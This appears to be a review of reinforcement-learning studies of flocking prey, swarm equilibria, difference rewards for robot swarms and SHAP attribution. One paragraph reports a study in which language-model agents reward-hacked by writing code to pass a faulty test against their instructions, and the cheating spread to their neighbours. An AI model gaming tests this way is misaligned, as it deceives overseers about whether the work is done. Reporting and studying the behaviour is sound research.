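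Walls can draw agents to the same places. Ivanov and Palamas found that without a penalty for hitting walls, their prey picked a corner and stayed there until the episode ended. A square has only four corners, so these prey will often end up together even if they ignore each other.

### How joined edges gather agents that ignore each other

Researchers often join opposite edges of the world to avoid such effects. Li and colleagues describe this as a way to approximate a large or infinite space. The approximation fails for a fleeing animal, because in infinite space it would never meet the same predator coming from the other side.

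Put a predator at the origin of a square of side $L$ with joined edges, and let an agent flee from it along the horizontal axis. At position $x$, its distance from the predator is

$$\min(x,\; L-x)$$

The distance grows until $x = L/2$. Beyond that point the predator is closer in the other direction, so an agent that always flees by the shortest route turns back and ends up hovering around $L/2$.

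*Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020) represents a square world with wrap-around edges by unrolling it, which means laying copies of the square side by side. One step of unrolling in each direction gives nine squares, each with its own copy of every predator. The prey is attracted to the lines midway between predators. With a single predator in a square of side $L$, the midway lines between its copies are $x = L/2$ and $y = L/2$.

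An agent on the line $x = L/2$, at a height $y$ between 0 and $L/2$, does not stay where it is. Fleeing the copy on its left takes it up and to the right, and fleeing the copy on its right takes it up and to the left. The sideways movements cancel, so at speed $v$ it climbs the line at an average rate of

$$v\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{(L/2)^2+y^2}}$$

The agent stops climbing at $(L/2, L/2)$, the farthest point in the world from the predator, at a distance of $L/\sqrt{2}$. In Hahn and colleagues' training world, where $L$ was 40, the line passes 20 units from the predator at its closest, and the farthest point is 28.3 units away. An agent that reaches the line at a height of 10 climbs at 45 per cent of its speed at first and 71 per cent by the end. Apart from those that start exactly on an axis, all agents fleeing a stationary predator in this way converge on the same point without needing to see each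 other.

Hahn and colleagues reported in 2019 that their trained prey gathered along such lines. With several predators, the lines become the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, where Mi and colleagues found that prey gather.

In Li and colleagues' two-metre square, one predator creates two lines with a total length of 4 metres. By a rough calculation, ten prey scattered at random along these lines would be about 0.20 metres from their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.32 metres if they were scattered over the whole square. A distance of 0.20 metres is a degree of sparsity of 0.14 on the researchers' scale, about the same as in their established flocks.

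But those flocks faced three predators, which, if evenly spaced, have boundaries totalling roughly 6.5 metres. Ten prey scattered along that length would be no closer to each other than expected by chance. To end up as close together as the flocks did without responding to each other, prey would also have to drift along the boundaries to the few points where the boundaries meet. Fleeing the nearest predator produces that drift, but only if the predators stay in place long enough. A shared destination could therefore explain the spacing of Li's prey, but the geometry alone does not show that it does.

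Limits on turning may explain some of the alignment too. Hahn's prey could turn by 90 degrees or more in a single step, and they quivered. Li's could turn by at most about 3 degrees per step, so they could not reverse when they reached a boundary. Running along it would have been easier, and neighbours running along the same boundary often face the same way.

### Telling attraction from a shared destination

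Experimenters can use four tests to find out whether prey respond to each other or only to the predator, but the two explanations predict different results in only two of them.

| Test | If prey are attracted to each other | If prey only share a destination |
|---|---|---|
| Train without predators | No group, because company brings no benefit | No group |
| Fix the predator in one spot | A group forms | A group forms, at the farthest point |
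| Remove predators after training | The group can persist | The group has nothing to hold it together |
| Hide neighbours from each other | The group disappears | The group remains |

When Li and colleagues trained prey without predators, spacing and alignment stayed at their starting values, which they count as support for the idea that survival pressure produces swarms. The result does show that the predators mattered, but removing them left a reward made up only of penalties for pushing and turning. The best policy was therefore to neither push nor turn, and prey with no reason to move would not flock under either explanation.

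When the predator was fixed in one spot, Hahn and colleagues' prey still bunched together, but they did so as far from the predator as possible, where agents that ignored each other would also have ended up.

Their comparison with TurnAway, the policy that ignores other prey, is better evidence that the learned prey respond to their neighbours. When the predator moved, TurnAway left more prey unclustered than the learned policy did, so the joined edges alone did not reproduce the learned groups. Hahn and colleagues do not report running TurnAway with a fixed predator, where it should also produce a tight group.

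In the same experiment, however, the policy that tended to form one large cluster could see only one neighbour, while the policy that formed looser groups could see five. If grouping depended on information about neighbours, the policy that saw more of them would more naturally form the large cluster. The two policies also came from different learning algorithms and had different turning options, so this is only a hint.

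Removing the predators after training is more informative. Li and colleagues' prey still aligned, while Mi and colleagues found that prey drew closer together when predators were present but not after they were removed. This suggests that the predators caused the prey to draw closer and that the alignment had some other cause.

The test has a flaw, though, in how it represents absent predators to the network. The observation has room for six predators, and the program fills unused places with zeros. When prey could see the whole world during training, three predators always occupied the first three places. Removing them sets these places to zero as well, but a relative position of (0, 0) means that a predator is at the prey animal's own position. Mi and colleagues used this meaning in another experiment, where they set the nearest predator's position to (0, 0) to remove all clues about its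 direction, and prey in a walled square circled steadily. Prey tested "without predators" therefore respond to an input that places predators on top of them. This input gives no direction to flee in, so their alignment cannot come from fleeing in a common direction, but the test does not show how trained prey behave when they are safe.

The prey in this test could also align without responding to their neighbours. Each prey animal observes its own heading relative to the fixed axes of the world, and all prey use the same network. If that network turned every animal north-east whenever the predator inputs were constant, the prey would align. Running the same policy many times and checking whether the flocks always head the same way would reveal this, but neither team reports such a check. Mi and colleagues found that coordination vanished when they retrained the networks without relative positions.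 This is some evidence against a shared preferred direction, because the prey could still observe their own headings.

The most direct test is to hide each agent's neighbours from it. When Chaturvedi and colleagues did this to their foragers, the foragers stopped gathering. The most extensive attempt with prey fleeing a predator is in a master's thesis whose main aim was to reproduce Hahn's result.

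### A replication that failed

de Lange (2023), in *Can predatory pressure explain flocking behavior?*, wanted to extend the 2019 experiment to three dimensions and began by rebuilding the two-dimensional version. The agents could see zero, one, two or five neighbours. Combining these options with two group sizes, two prey speeds and two lengths of chase gave 32 configurations. De Lange trained each configuration three times and analysed the run in which the predator ate the fewest prey.

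Blind agents, which could not see their neighbours and so could not respond to them, formed the most clusters at both group sizes. Their clusters were about as large as those of agents that could see neighbours. The most flock-like movement in the study, with prey fleeing together in one direction, also appeared in a group of twenty blind agents. Within clusters, headings differed from the average by 0.87 radians for blind agents, 0.76 for agents that saw one neighbour and 0.86 for those that saw two. The difference between 0.87 and 0.76 was statistically significant, but de Lange attributed the significance to the large amount of data and considered the difference too small to indicate flocking. Neither making the predator pause after each meal nor moving to three dimensions produced flocks.

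This is weak evidence against Hahn and colleagues. The 2019 paper left out some settings, and the code they supplied lacked final versions of the training loop and the predator. De Lange had to guess, among other things, how close prey must be to distract the predator, and how fast and how long the predator dashes. De Lange also could not rule out programming errors.

The guess about distraction may have mattered, because prey have less reason to group if the predator is often distracted even when they are scattered. De Lange's predator chose at random among prey within 0.4 units, in a square 2 units wide. A circle of that radius covers about an eighth of the square, so the predator would have an average of 1.3 animals in range if ten prey were scattered across it, and 2.5 if there were twenty.

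Many of the agents also failed at the simpler task of escaping. In one training run with twenty prey, the prey learned to spin in circles and ignore the predator. Prey reappeared elsewhere after being eaten, and the predator ate them 14,534 times during the test. In a second run of the same configuration, it ate them 8,486 times. We cannot tell whether fleeing well involves flocking from agents that have not learned to flee. De Lange concludes that the answer to the thesis's question is "unclear".

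Even if the replication was unfaithful, the blind agents show that clusters and parallel movement can arise without any response to neighbours, unless a programming error let the agents sense each other. De Lange identified the clusters with the same algorithm that Hahn and colleagues had used, so cluster counts from that algorithm cannot establish social behaviour without a blind group for comparison.

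### Shared policies and limited senses

Sharing or copying a policy can help grouping to spread. De Lange argues that an agent that starts to flock gains little while the others ignore it. Hahn and colleagues removed this obstacle by copying the learner's policy to all the prey. If the learner did slightly better by staying near others, all the prey stayed near others in the next episode, which made neighbours easier to find. Agents with separate policies would each have to learn to group while their neighbours were still wandering.

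A shared policy can also create the appearance of coordination. Löffler and colleagues' microscopic particles all circled in the same direction, which was set by chance during training. De Lange's blind agents shared a network and could observe their own position and heading, so a preference for one direction would have sent them all the same way. The thesis does not include a test of this explanation for the parallel fleeing. Training a separate network for each agent would test it, because each network could learn a different preferred direction.

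The shared policy also matters for interpreting the most striking result of Monter and colleagues, who emphasise that their selfish agents ended up sharing risk equally. The agents kept moving between the centre of the group and its edge, and averaged over more than about 500 steps, the domain of danger was almost the same for all of them. Because they learned a common policy from pooled experience, no agent had a lasting advantage that could have kept it in the centre. Their average risks therefore had to converge as long as the group kept mixing, but the mixing itself did not follow from the design. The simulation did not address whether an agent with its own policy could hold on to the centre.

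Agents can learn to group without sharing a policy. In Durve and colleagues' study, agents that learned separately all found the same rule. They sensed only relative angles, so a common compass direction could not have aligned them. In Brambati and colleagues' study, agents that learned separately also reached the same policy as agents that shared one, at least in groups of 100. Large flocks were less ordered when their agents trained separately, which the researchers attribute to individual agents not experiencing the full range of distances in the time available. Sharing a policy therefore helped here by giving agents more experience, not by giving them a reason to group.

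Independent learners, including the foragers of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues and the newborn agents of Lee and colleagues, have also formed groups under rewards that did not depend on their neighbours. For prey that learn to escape predators by reinforcement learning, it is still unknown how much sharing a policy contributes to grouping, because Li and colleagues used a shared policy throughout and Hahn and colleagues used a copied one.

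Limited sensing restricts which behaviours agents can learn. Durve and colleagues call alignment the best way to keep a group together when agents can sense only their neighbours' velocities. An agent that could also sense positions might do better by turning towards a neighbour that was about to leave.

In Li and colleagues' simulation, each prey can see at most six neighbours. That was most of the group during training, with ten prey, but covers only a prey's immediate surroundings in tests with fifty. When the prey are scattered over the square, the sixth-nearest neighbour is roughly 0.9 metres away in a group of ten and roughly 0.4 metres away in a group of fifty. The flocks of fifty therefore show how the policy behaves outside its training conditions, so the training curves for ten prey are the better guide to what the reward produced.

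## Why individually rewarded groups can do badly as groups

An animal that joins or leaves a flock changes the other members' chances of being caught as well as its own. If it learns only from its own reward, it ignores its effect on them. A group of such learners can settle into behaviour where no member would gain by changing alone, even though every member would survive longer if several changed together.

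### What each update leaves out

Let $J_i$ be the return that agent $i$ can expect and $\theta_i$ the weights of its policy. Learning from its own reward moves $\theta_i$ in the direction that raises $J_i$. Raising the group's total would require a different direction:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\sum_j J_j=\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial\theta_i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial J_j}{\partial\theta_i}$$

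The last term is the effect of agent $i$'s change on the other agents' return, and agent $i$ does not learn from it. Parameter sharing does not add this term back, just as it did not for Li and colleagues' prey.

If learning settles, it settles where no agent can gain from a small change to its own policy. A Nash equilibrium is the stronger condition that no agent can gain from any change of its own. With $a_i^*$ for agent $i$'s strategy, $a_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff, it requires that

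$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent and every alternative $a_i$. The condition compares an agent's payoffs only with its own, so an equilibrium can be good or bad for the group. Learning need not reach one at all. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, two learners can chase each other's latest strategy indefinitely.

### Ten agents that swarm or flee

In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2020) reused their simulation from a year earlier, in which a predator picks its target at random from the prey near it. They gave each of ten agents a fixed policy, either the swarming policy that agents had learned in a group of ten or TurnAway, which simply flees. They ran every mixture of the two and recorded how many steps the agents survived on average.

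| Fleeing | Swarming | Survival of a fleeing agent | Survival of a swarming agent | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 517 | 517 |
| 1 | 9 | 415 | 561 | 546 |
| 2 | 8 | 476 | 590 | 567 |
| 3 | 7 | 530 | 611 | 587 |
| 4 | 6 | 576 | 612 | 598 |
| 5 | 5 | 620 | 619 | 620 |
| 6 | 4 | 642 | 614 | 631 |
| 7 | 3 | 619 | 610 | 616 |
| 8 | 2 | 575 | 598 | 580 |
| 9 | 1 | 412 | 582 | 429 |
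| 10 | 0 | 183 | – | 183 |

An agent that changes its policy moves the group up or down one row, so comparing neighbouring rows is enough to find the equilibria. When all ten agents swarm, each survives 517 steps, and one that switched to fleeing would survive only 415, so no agent gains by switching and this is an equilibrium. Seven fleeing and three swarming is also an equilibrium. A fleeing agent survives 619 steps and would survive 614 if it joined the swarm, while a swarming agent survives 610 and would survive 575 if it fled. In every other row, at least one agent can gain by switching.

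The group does best with six agents fleeing and four swarming, which gives a mean survival of about 631 steps. This mixture is not an equilibrium, because a swarming agent can gain 5 steps by fleeing, raising its survival from 614 to 619. Its switch shortens the survival of the six agents already fleeing by 23 steps each and of the three still swarming by 4 steps each, a total loss of 150 steps.

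The all-swarming equilibrium has the opposite problem, since the first agent to leave helps the others but harms itself. It survives 102 fewer steps, while the nine that stay gain 44 each, or 396 in total. An agent that learns from its own survival will therefore go back to the swarm. If three agents left together, each would survive 530 steps rather than 517, but any one of them could survive even longer by returning alone. Returning stops being an advantage only when five agents are fleeing.

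Mixing also reduces the number of captures. When a new agent replaces each one caught, the six-to-four mixture loses about 16 agents per 1,000 steps, compared with about 19 for an all-swarming group and about 55 for an all-fleeing group.

The evidence is stronger for the all-swarming equilibrium, which is stable by a margin of 102 steps. The seven-to-three equilibrium depends on the difference between 619 and 614, which is less than 1 per cent, and the published table gives no margins of error. If the true figure for a fleeing agent in that mixture were 613, the six-to-four mixture would be an equilibrium as well as the best outcome. Both results also hold only among agents restricted to these two policies, and a third policy might do better against either mixture.

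The method used to train the swarm could not have produced a mixture of swarming and fleeing agents, because it copied one agent's policy to all the others. If all ten agents were fleeing, a learner that switched to swarming would survive 582 steps instead of 183. Once the others had copied it, they would all survive 517 steps. A learner that then tried fleeing would survive only 415, so it would have no reason to keep fleeing.

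### Why fleeing did better in the earlier experiment

These figures seem to contradict *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which reported in 2019 that fleeing was better than swarming for both the individual agent and the group. In the 2020 table, ten fleeing agents survive about a third as long as ten swarming ones.

The two experiments tested the policies differently. In 2019, the researchers trained agents in groups of ten but compared the policies in larger groups. They also replaced each caught agent with a new one at a random position. In the 2020 mixtures, the new agent appeared at the densest spot of the swarm so that it would not disturb the swarm's behaviour.

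That placement rule may have affected the figures considerably. A swarming agent respawns where its policy would have taken it anyway. In an all-fleeing group, the densest spot may be in a pack running just ahead of the predator, which would help explain a survival time of only 183 steps. Hahn and colleagues did not repeat the mixtures with random placement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

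Crowding alone is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. When the researchers kept ten agents but doubled the sides of the arena, pure fleeing clearly beat pure swarming. In 2019, fleeing also did better when more agents shared the original space. If crowding were the only cause, its effect would have to reverse twice as density increased. Halving the sides of the arena instead produced an equilibrium with four agents fleeing and six swarming. Whether the swarm is a good outcome for its members depends on details of the simulation that are unrelated to their reward.

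The 2019 paper compared the swarm to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The table partly confirms this comparison, since swarming can be a poor equilibrium. But swarming is not always the better choice, because when five agents are fleeing, a swarming agent gains by joining them. Universal fleeing, which corresponds to mutual silence, is also the worst outcome in the table. The comparison fits the larger arena better, because universal fleeing beats universal swarming there.

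Hahn and colleagues also suggest that a large swarm may pressure others to join by making it more dangerous to stay outside. The table gives mixed support for this. A fleeing agent survives 642 steps when five of the nine others also flee and 415 when all nine swarm, but only 183 when all nine flee.

### Learners that fail to coordinate

A group can also do badly because its members never settle on stable behaviour. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studied agents on square grids, 8 to 32 cells wide, that each had a single goal. An agent earned one point for reaching the goal, lost 0.005 points per step, and gained nothing when others arrived. A test episode counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

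The agents used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each action and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Yamaguchi measured the stability of learning by how much the errors in these estimates varied. Three patterns appeared across 19 combinations of grid size and density. On small grids with few agents, success and stability were both high. On the largest or most crowded grids, almost no episode succeeded, a state that Yamaguchi calls jammed or disordered. In a fragile region between these two, agents repeatedly learned to arrive together and then lost the ability.

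Yamaguchi attributes the fragile region to "kernel drift", another name for the moving-target problem. The severity of the drift depends on the number of agents and how much room they have. The failure can happen without a conflict of interest like the one in the swarm-or-flee table.

The word "independent" in the title could mislead, because all the agents shared one network and differed only in an identifying number that each fed into it. When Yamaguchi removed the number, success no longer varied with density and the three patterns disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the drift. That may be true of the drift that comes from agents behaving differently, but a shared policy also changes during training, which changes every agent's environment.

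The boundaries between the patterns are less certain than the term "phase" suggests. Yamaguchi set the thresholds at the 60th percentile of the measured values, so some conditions had to fall on each side. The rule for ending an episode may also have affected the results. Episodes stopped once the group's total reward reached 0.8 points per agent. Four agents can reach that total only if all of them arrive, but eight agents can reach it with seven quick arrivals. If test episodes followed the same rule, it would often have stopped larger groups before the last agent arrived, which would have counted as a failure.

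### Rewards that include the effect on others

Designers can try to avoid poor equilibria by aligning each agent's reward with the group's score. A reward is aligned if any change in the agent's behaviour that raises the reward also raises the score. The simplest aligned reward gives every agent the whole score, but an agent that does nothing receives as much as one that does all the work. In a large group, an agent can hardly learn from this reward whether its own action affected the score.

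The difference reward avoids this by subtracting the score that the group would have had without the agent:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i})$$

Here $G(a)$ is the group's score when everyone takes part, and $G(a_{-i})$ is the score with agent $i$ absent. The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so if the agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's score.

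Suppose two robots each choose one of two items to collect. Item A is worth 10 points and item B is worth 4. If both choose the same item, the group collects it only once, and under a selfish reward each robot gets half the item's value.

| Robot 1, robot 2 | Group score | Selfish rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| B, A | 14 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
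| B, B | 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With selfish rewards, both robots go for A. A robot that switched to B would get 4 points instead of 5, so neither switches, and the group gets 10 points instead of a possible 14. With difference rewards, a robot that duplicates the other's choice of A earns nothing, because the group would have collected A without it, but switching to B earns it 4. Once the robots have split up, neither gains by changing, so the only equilibria are the two best outcomes.

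Giving both robots the whole group score would also make splitting up worthwhile, but the difference reward works better when there are many other robots. If fifty robots elsewhere bring in anything from 0 to 200 points, the group score can vary by up to 200 regardless of what these two do, whereas the difference reward subtracts those points.

The same principle would remove the trap in the swarm-or-flee table. The group's total survival rises with each agent that leaves the swarm until six are fleeing, and then it falls. Agents with separate policies, each rewarded for its effect on that total, could therefore reach the best mixture one switch at a time, whether they started from all swarming or all fleeing. Hahn and colleagues did not train agents this way.

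Aligned rewards still do not guarantee the best outcome. If a valuable item takes two robots to lift, neither gains by going to it alone, so both may keep collecting small items. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) therefore claim only that learners with aligned rewards will reach at least a local optimum, which no single robot can improve on. They also cite earlier work in which agents with identical rewards settled on a poor equilibrium.

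A difference reward is also not an individual reward in the sense used so far, because it depends on how the group performs. A swarm that forms under it reflects the score the designer chose, so it is weak evidence about whether a selfish agent benefits from grouping.

### Estimating a robot's effect on its neighbours

A robot in a swarm usually cannot see the group's score, and it cannot see what the score would have been without it. Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, proposes using time as the measure instead. A foraging robot alternates between working and avoiding collisions. If it maximises only its own working time, it will push into the nest even when this blocks robots trying to get out.

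Kaminka scores each robot $j$ over the interval from one collision to the next. The robot gains $\beta$ for each unit of working time $P_j$ and loses $\alpha$ for each unit of avoidance time $C_j$. To estimate what would have happened without robot $i$, Kaminka assumes that there would have been no collision and that the others would have worked throughout, earning $\beta(P_j + C_j)$ each. Robot $i$ itself would have contributed nothing. Subtracting this from the actual score leaves

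$$D_i = \beta P_i - \alpha C_i - (\alpha+\beta)\sum_{j\neq i} C_j$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a 20-second interval, a robot that pushes forward spends 2 seconds avoiding others and 18 working, but holds up three robots for 10 seconds each. If it backs off, it spends 6 seconds avoiding others and 14 working, and holds up the three robots for only 2 seconds each. If only its own time counts, pushing forward scores 16 and backing off scores 8. Under the difference reward, pushing forward scores $16 - 60 = -44$ and backing off scores $8 - 12 = -4$, so the robot should back off.

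The reward is aligned over a long run if every collision involves every robot, because Kaminka then subtracts $\beta$ per second for each of the other robots, whatever robot $i$ does. In practice, most collisions involve only a few robots, and a robot cannot measure how long it delays them. Kaminka therefore has each robot use its own average avoidance time to estimate the delay for every neighbour it can see. As a result, the amount subtracted for a given collision is nearly the same whether the robot pushed or backed off. The robot can still learn which manoeuvres lead to fewer or less crowded collisions, but it gets no direct information about whom it has delayed.

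Kaminka reports that, over 15 years of experiments, robots that learned from time-based rewards outperformed robots with hand-tuned collision avoidance, and that later, aligned versions of the reward improved the results further. But there is no proof that robots learning separately from these rewards will reach the best outcome for the group. Some robots learned to move about while achieving almost nothing, because they earned reward for time spent working even when their method was ineffective.

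Kaminka and Douchan compared a selfish reward with several aligned ones in a simulated warehouse, where robots about to collide learned whether to evade for 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. The selfish reward measured only the share of time that a robot lost to avoidance. The aligned rewards added an estimate of the time it made its neighbours lose. The selfish reward did best with ordinary Q-learning, but one of the aligned rewards did best with a version that allows for the varying time between collisions.

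The researchers also tested small wheeled robots that searched for items on a 150 by 80 centimetre table in hour-long runs. With four robots, the group did best when all of them used the short evasion, and robots learning from the selfish reward came close to matching that result. With eight, the best groups contained robots with different behaviours. These tests support the claim that larger groups benefit from a mixture of behaviours, much as the swarm-or-flee table does. They give weaker support to the claim that the aligned reward improves performance.

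### Simulating the group without one robot

A central computer can estimate a robot's contribution more directly by simulating what would have happened without it. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024), using laser-driven spheres like those that Löffler and colleagues trained to forage. The spheres had to move a rod 100 micrometres long, which one sphere could not move effectively alone.

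At the end of every ten-second action, the computer recorded how far the rod had turned, which was the group's score $P_t$. For each robot $i$, it then returned to the start of the interval and simulated the same ten seconds with that robot missing, to get $P_{t\setminus i}$. After correcting for the simulation's overall error, it rewarded the robot with

$$r_{t,i} = k\,(P_t - P_{t\setminus i})$$

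where $k$ only sets the scale. A robot pushing usefully on the end of the rod earned a positive reward, and one pushing the wrong way earned a negative one. The simulation could be crude because it had to predict only one short interval at a time.

The robots trained in groups of 30 to 35, using a shared policy. At first they moved at random, and some turned the rod by bumping into it. After about ten episodes they had learned to approach the rod, and from about the twentieth they began to push systematically on opposite ends. The rotation speed levelled off by about the fortieth. Because each robot's push adds a little to the rotation, removing one robot changes the score even before the group has learned to coordinate. The robots would have much less to learn from if the object moved only when enough of them pushed at once.

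In simulations, robots trained with difference rewards learned faster and ended up performing better than robots that were all given the group's score. Difference rewards also did better than a hand-designed reward for the turning force each robot applied. The hand-designed reward led to a biased strategy. This comparison is the best evidence here for the difference reward because it changes the reward while keeping the task the same.

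Carrying the rod to a chosen position and angle was harder. The robots learned this task in simulation, with the score measuring how much closer the rod had come to its target. They then succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials with the real system. It is harder to credit difference rewards for success in this task, because every robot also received 500 points whenever the group succeeded.

The system can steer up to 200 microrobots at once, but most of the training and testing used 25 to 40. Groups trained to rotate the rod kept about half their best performance with only nine robots. They also did worse at more than twice their training size, because robots crowded around the rod and blocked one another. When Heuthe and colleagues retrained simulated groups at each size, performance kept rising as they added robots. The crowding was therefore at least partly due to using a policy in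 a larger group than it was trained for.

### Cheating that spreads between language models

Changing the reward can help only while agents are still learning from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found an unwanted collective outcome among language-model agents whose weights stayed fixed. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. In networks of 256 agents, each could see the previous code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Nobody had specified that cheating should spread, but the result differs from flocking because the agents did not move or learn from rewards during the experiment. Vaid also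 did not test whether widespread cheating was an equilibrium. On a second problem, however, none of the agents in the networks cheated, and in a separate experiment one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also slowed the spread. After three further rounds, 12 per cent of agents cheated when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent.

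## Finding which observations drive each agent

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each observed position or heading contributed to an agent's action, such as a prey animal turning left at a particular moment. Comparing returns can show whether the animal gains from staying in a flock, but not what made it turn. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint payout among players, to the outputs of trained models. Mi and colleagues applied SHAP to their trained prey.

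### Dividing an output among the inputs

Suppose a policy has only two inputs, the positions of the nearest predator and the nearest neighbour. Relative to the policy's average output, the predator's position alone changes the turn by 0.3, the neighbour's alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.5. If the predator's position comes first, it adds 0.3 and the neighbour's adds the remaining 0.2. If the neighbour's position comes first, it adds 0.1 and the predator's adds 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives the predator's position a share of 0.35 and the neighbour's 0.15.

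With any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset of $F$ that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, this proportion is always one half.

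The shares add up to the whole change in output, 0.5 in this case. Inputs that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output gets nothing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, state these conditions for policies, along with one about mixtures of policies, and prove that only the Shapley value meets them all. This is a good reason to divide the change this way, but it doesn't determine how to define $v(S)$, and most problems with SHAP come from that choice.

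The shares also don't show how inputs work together. In the example, the neighbour's position adds 0.1 on its own but 0.2 once the predator's position is known. The final shares alone don't show that the prey animal responds more strongly to its neighbour when it knows where the predator is.

### Why SHAP needs background samples

A network with a fixed number of inputs cannot run with some of them left blank. Zero is not a neutral substitute, because a relative position of zero puts the predator on top of the prey animal. SHAP instead borrows the missing values from other recorded observations, called background samples, and averages the results:

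$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

The network $f$ receives the actual values $x_S$ for the inputs in $S$ and values from the $k$-th of $K$ background samples for the rest. To find the effect of the predator's position alone, the program keeps that position fixed, inserts neighbour positions from, say, 100 other moments, and averages the 100 resulting turns. It then subtracts the average turn over the background samples.

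The choice of background therefore affects how much credit each observation gets. A nearby predator will probably get a large share of the credit for a sharp turn if the background consists of calm moments, but may get only a small share if it consists of chases, in which a predator is always close.

SHAP's results also depend on chance. Each prey animal observes at least 41 numbers, which can form more than two trillion subsets, so SHAP programs usually have to sample the subsets as well as the background data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and inputs with different sets of 100 background samples, a common number in the official SHAP tutorials. For one credit decision, the top three features in one run included none of the top three from another. The models were classifiers rather than policies, and averaging over many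 observations should remove some of the variation, but it would not correct an imbalance in a background that all the observations share.

### What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

Replacing an input with its value from another moment treats the inputs as independent, but in a flock they are not. A prey animal's observation lists predators from nearest to farthest. If the nearest is 0.3 metres away and the next is 0.5, a background sample might replace the 0.3 with 0.8, putting the "nearest" predator farther away than the second nearest. The simulation cannot produce such an observation, so the network was never trained on one.

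Headings cause a similar problem. A perfectly aligned flock might travel 10 degrees east of north half the time and 10 degrees west of north the other half. Network A outputs an animal's own heading. Network B outputs four times that heading minus three times the neighbour's heading. While the flock stays aligned, the two headings are equal, so the networks give identical outputs. When the flock travels 10 degrees east of north, both networks output 10, but SHAP can divide that 10 between the two headings in very different ways.

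| Method | Network | Share of own heading | Share of neighbour's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values from any moment (marginal) | A | 10 | 0 |
| Missing values from any moment (marginal) | B | 40 | −30 |
| Missing values that fit the known ones (conditional) | A | 5 | 5 |
| Missing values that fit the known ones (conditional) | B | 5 | 5 |

The marginal version correctly distinguishes between the networks, since only B would react if the neighbour suddenly turned. But it gets the 40 and the −30 from opposed headings that never occur in this flock. Because the conditional version uses only realistic observations, it gives half the credit to a neighbour that network A ignores. *DynSHAP* (2026) similarly links the marginal version to the effect of intervening on an input, and the conditional version to what the model predicts for a realistic sample.

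Researchers disagree about which version to use. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model such as network B. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version, because they think a policy's output for an impossible state has no clear interpretation. They also report the argument for the marginal version, which is that it never credits an input the model does not use. Ease of understanding is a poor guide to the choice, because analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated as clearest a variant that treats every missing input as independent of all the others, which makes unrealistic combinations more common.

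Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but offered feature independence as a simplifying assumption. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version. Mi and colleagues do not state which version they used, but their random background samples suggest the marginal one. If so, some of their scores depend on flocks that could not exist.

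### What made the prey turn

Mi and colleagues recorded 25,000 observations from 50 prey over 500 time steps and used 100 random background samples. They calculated separate scores for turning and forward acceleration. The relative position of the nearest predator had the strongest effect on turning.

This fits the idea that prey mainly flee and end up in the same places, but it does not rule out attraction to neighbours. The researchers ranked inputs individually and showed the top ten. The nearest predator's position takes up two inputs, and the positions of six neighbours take up twelve. If each predator input contributed 0.10 to a turn and each neighbour input contributed 0.02, the predator's inputs would rank first, although the neighbours would contribute more in total (0.24 against 0.20). Aas and colleagues propose combining the scores of dependent variables, which would make it possible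 to compare these totals. A weak pull towards neighbours could also gather a flock if it acted at every step.

The two coordinates of the predator's position received different scores, although the simulated world has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues attribute this to successive observations in the data not being independent, and to agents needing to turn differently depending on the predator's bearing, even at the same distance. For example, the difference could arise if a flock is travelling north with a predator behind it. The east–west coordinate then matters more, because which way to turn depends on whether the predator is slightly to the left or right. For a flock travelling east, the north–south coordinate would matter more.

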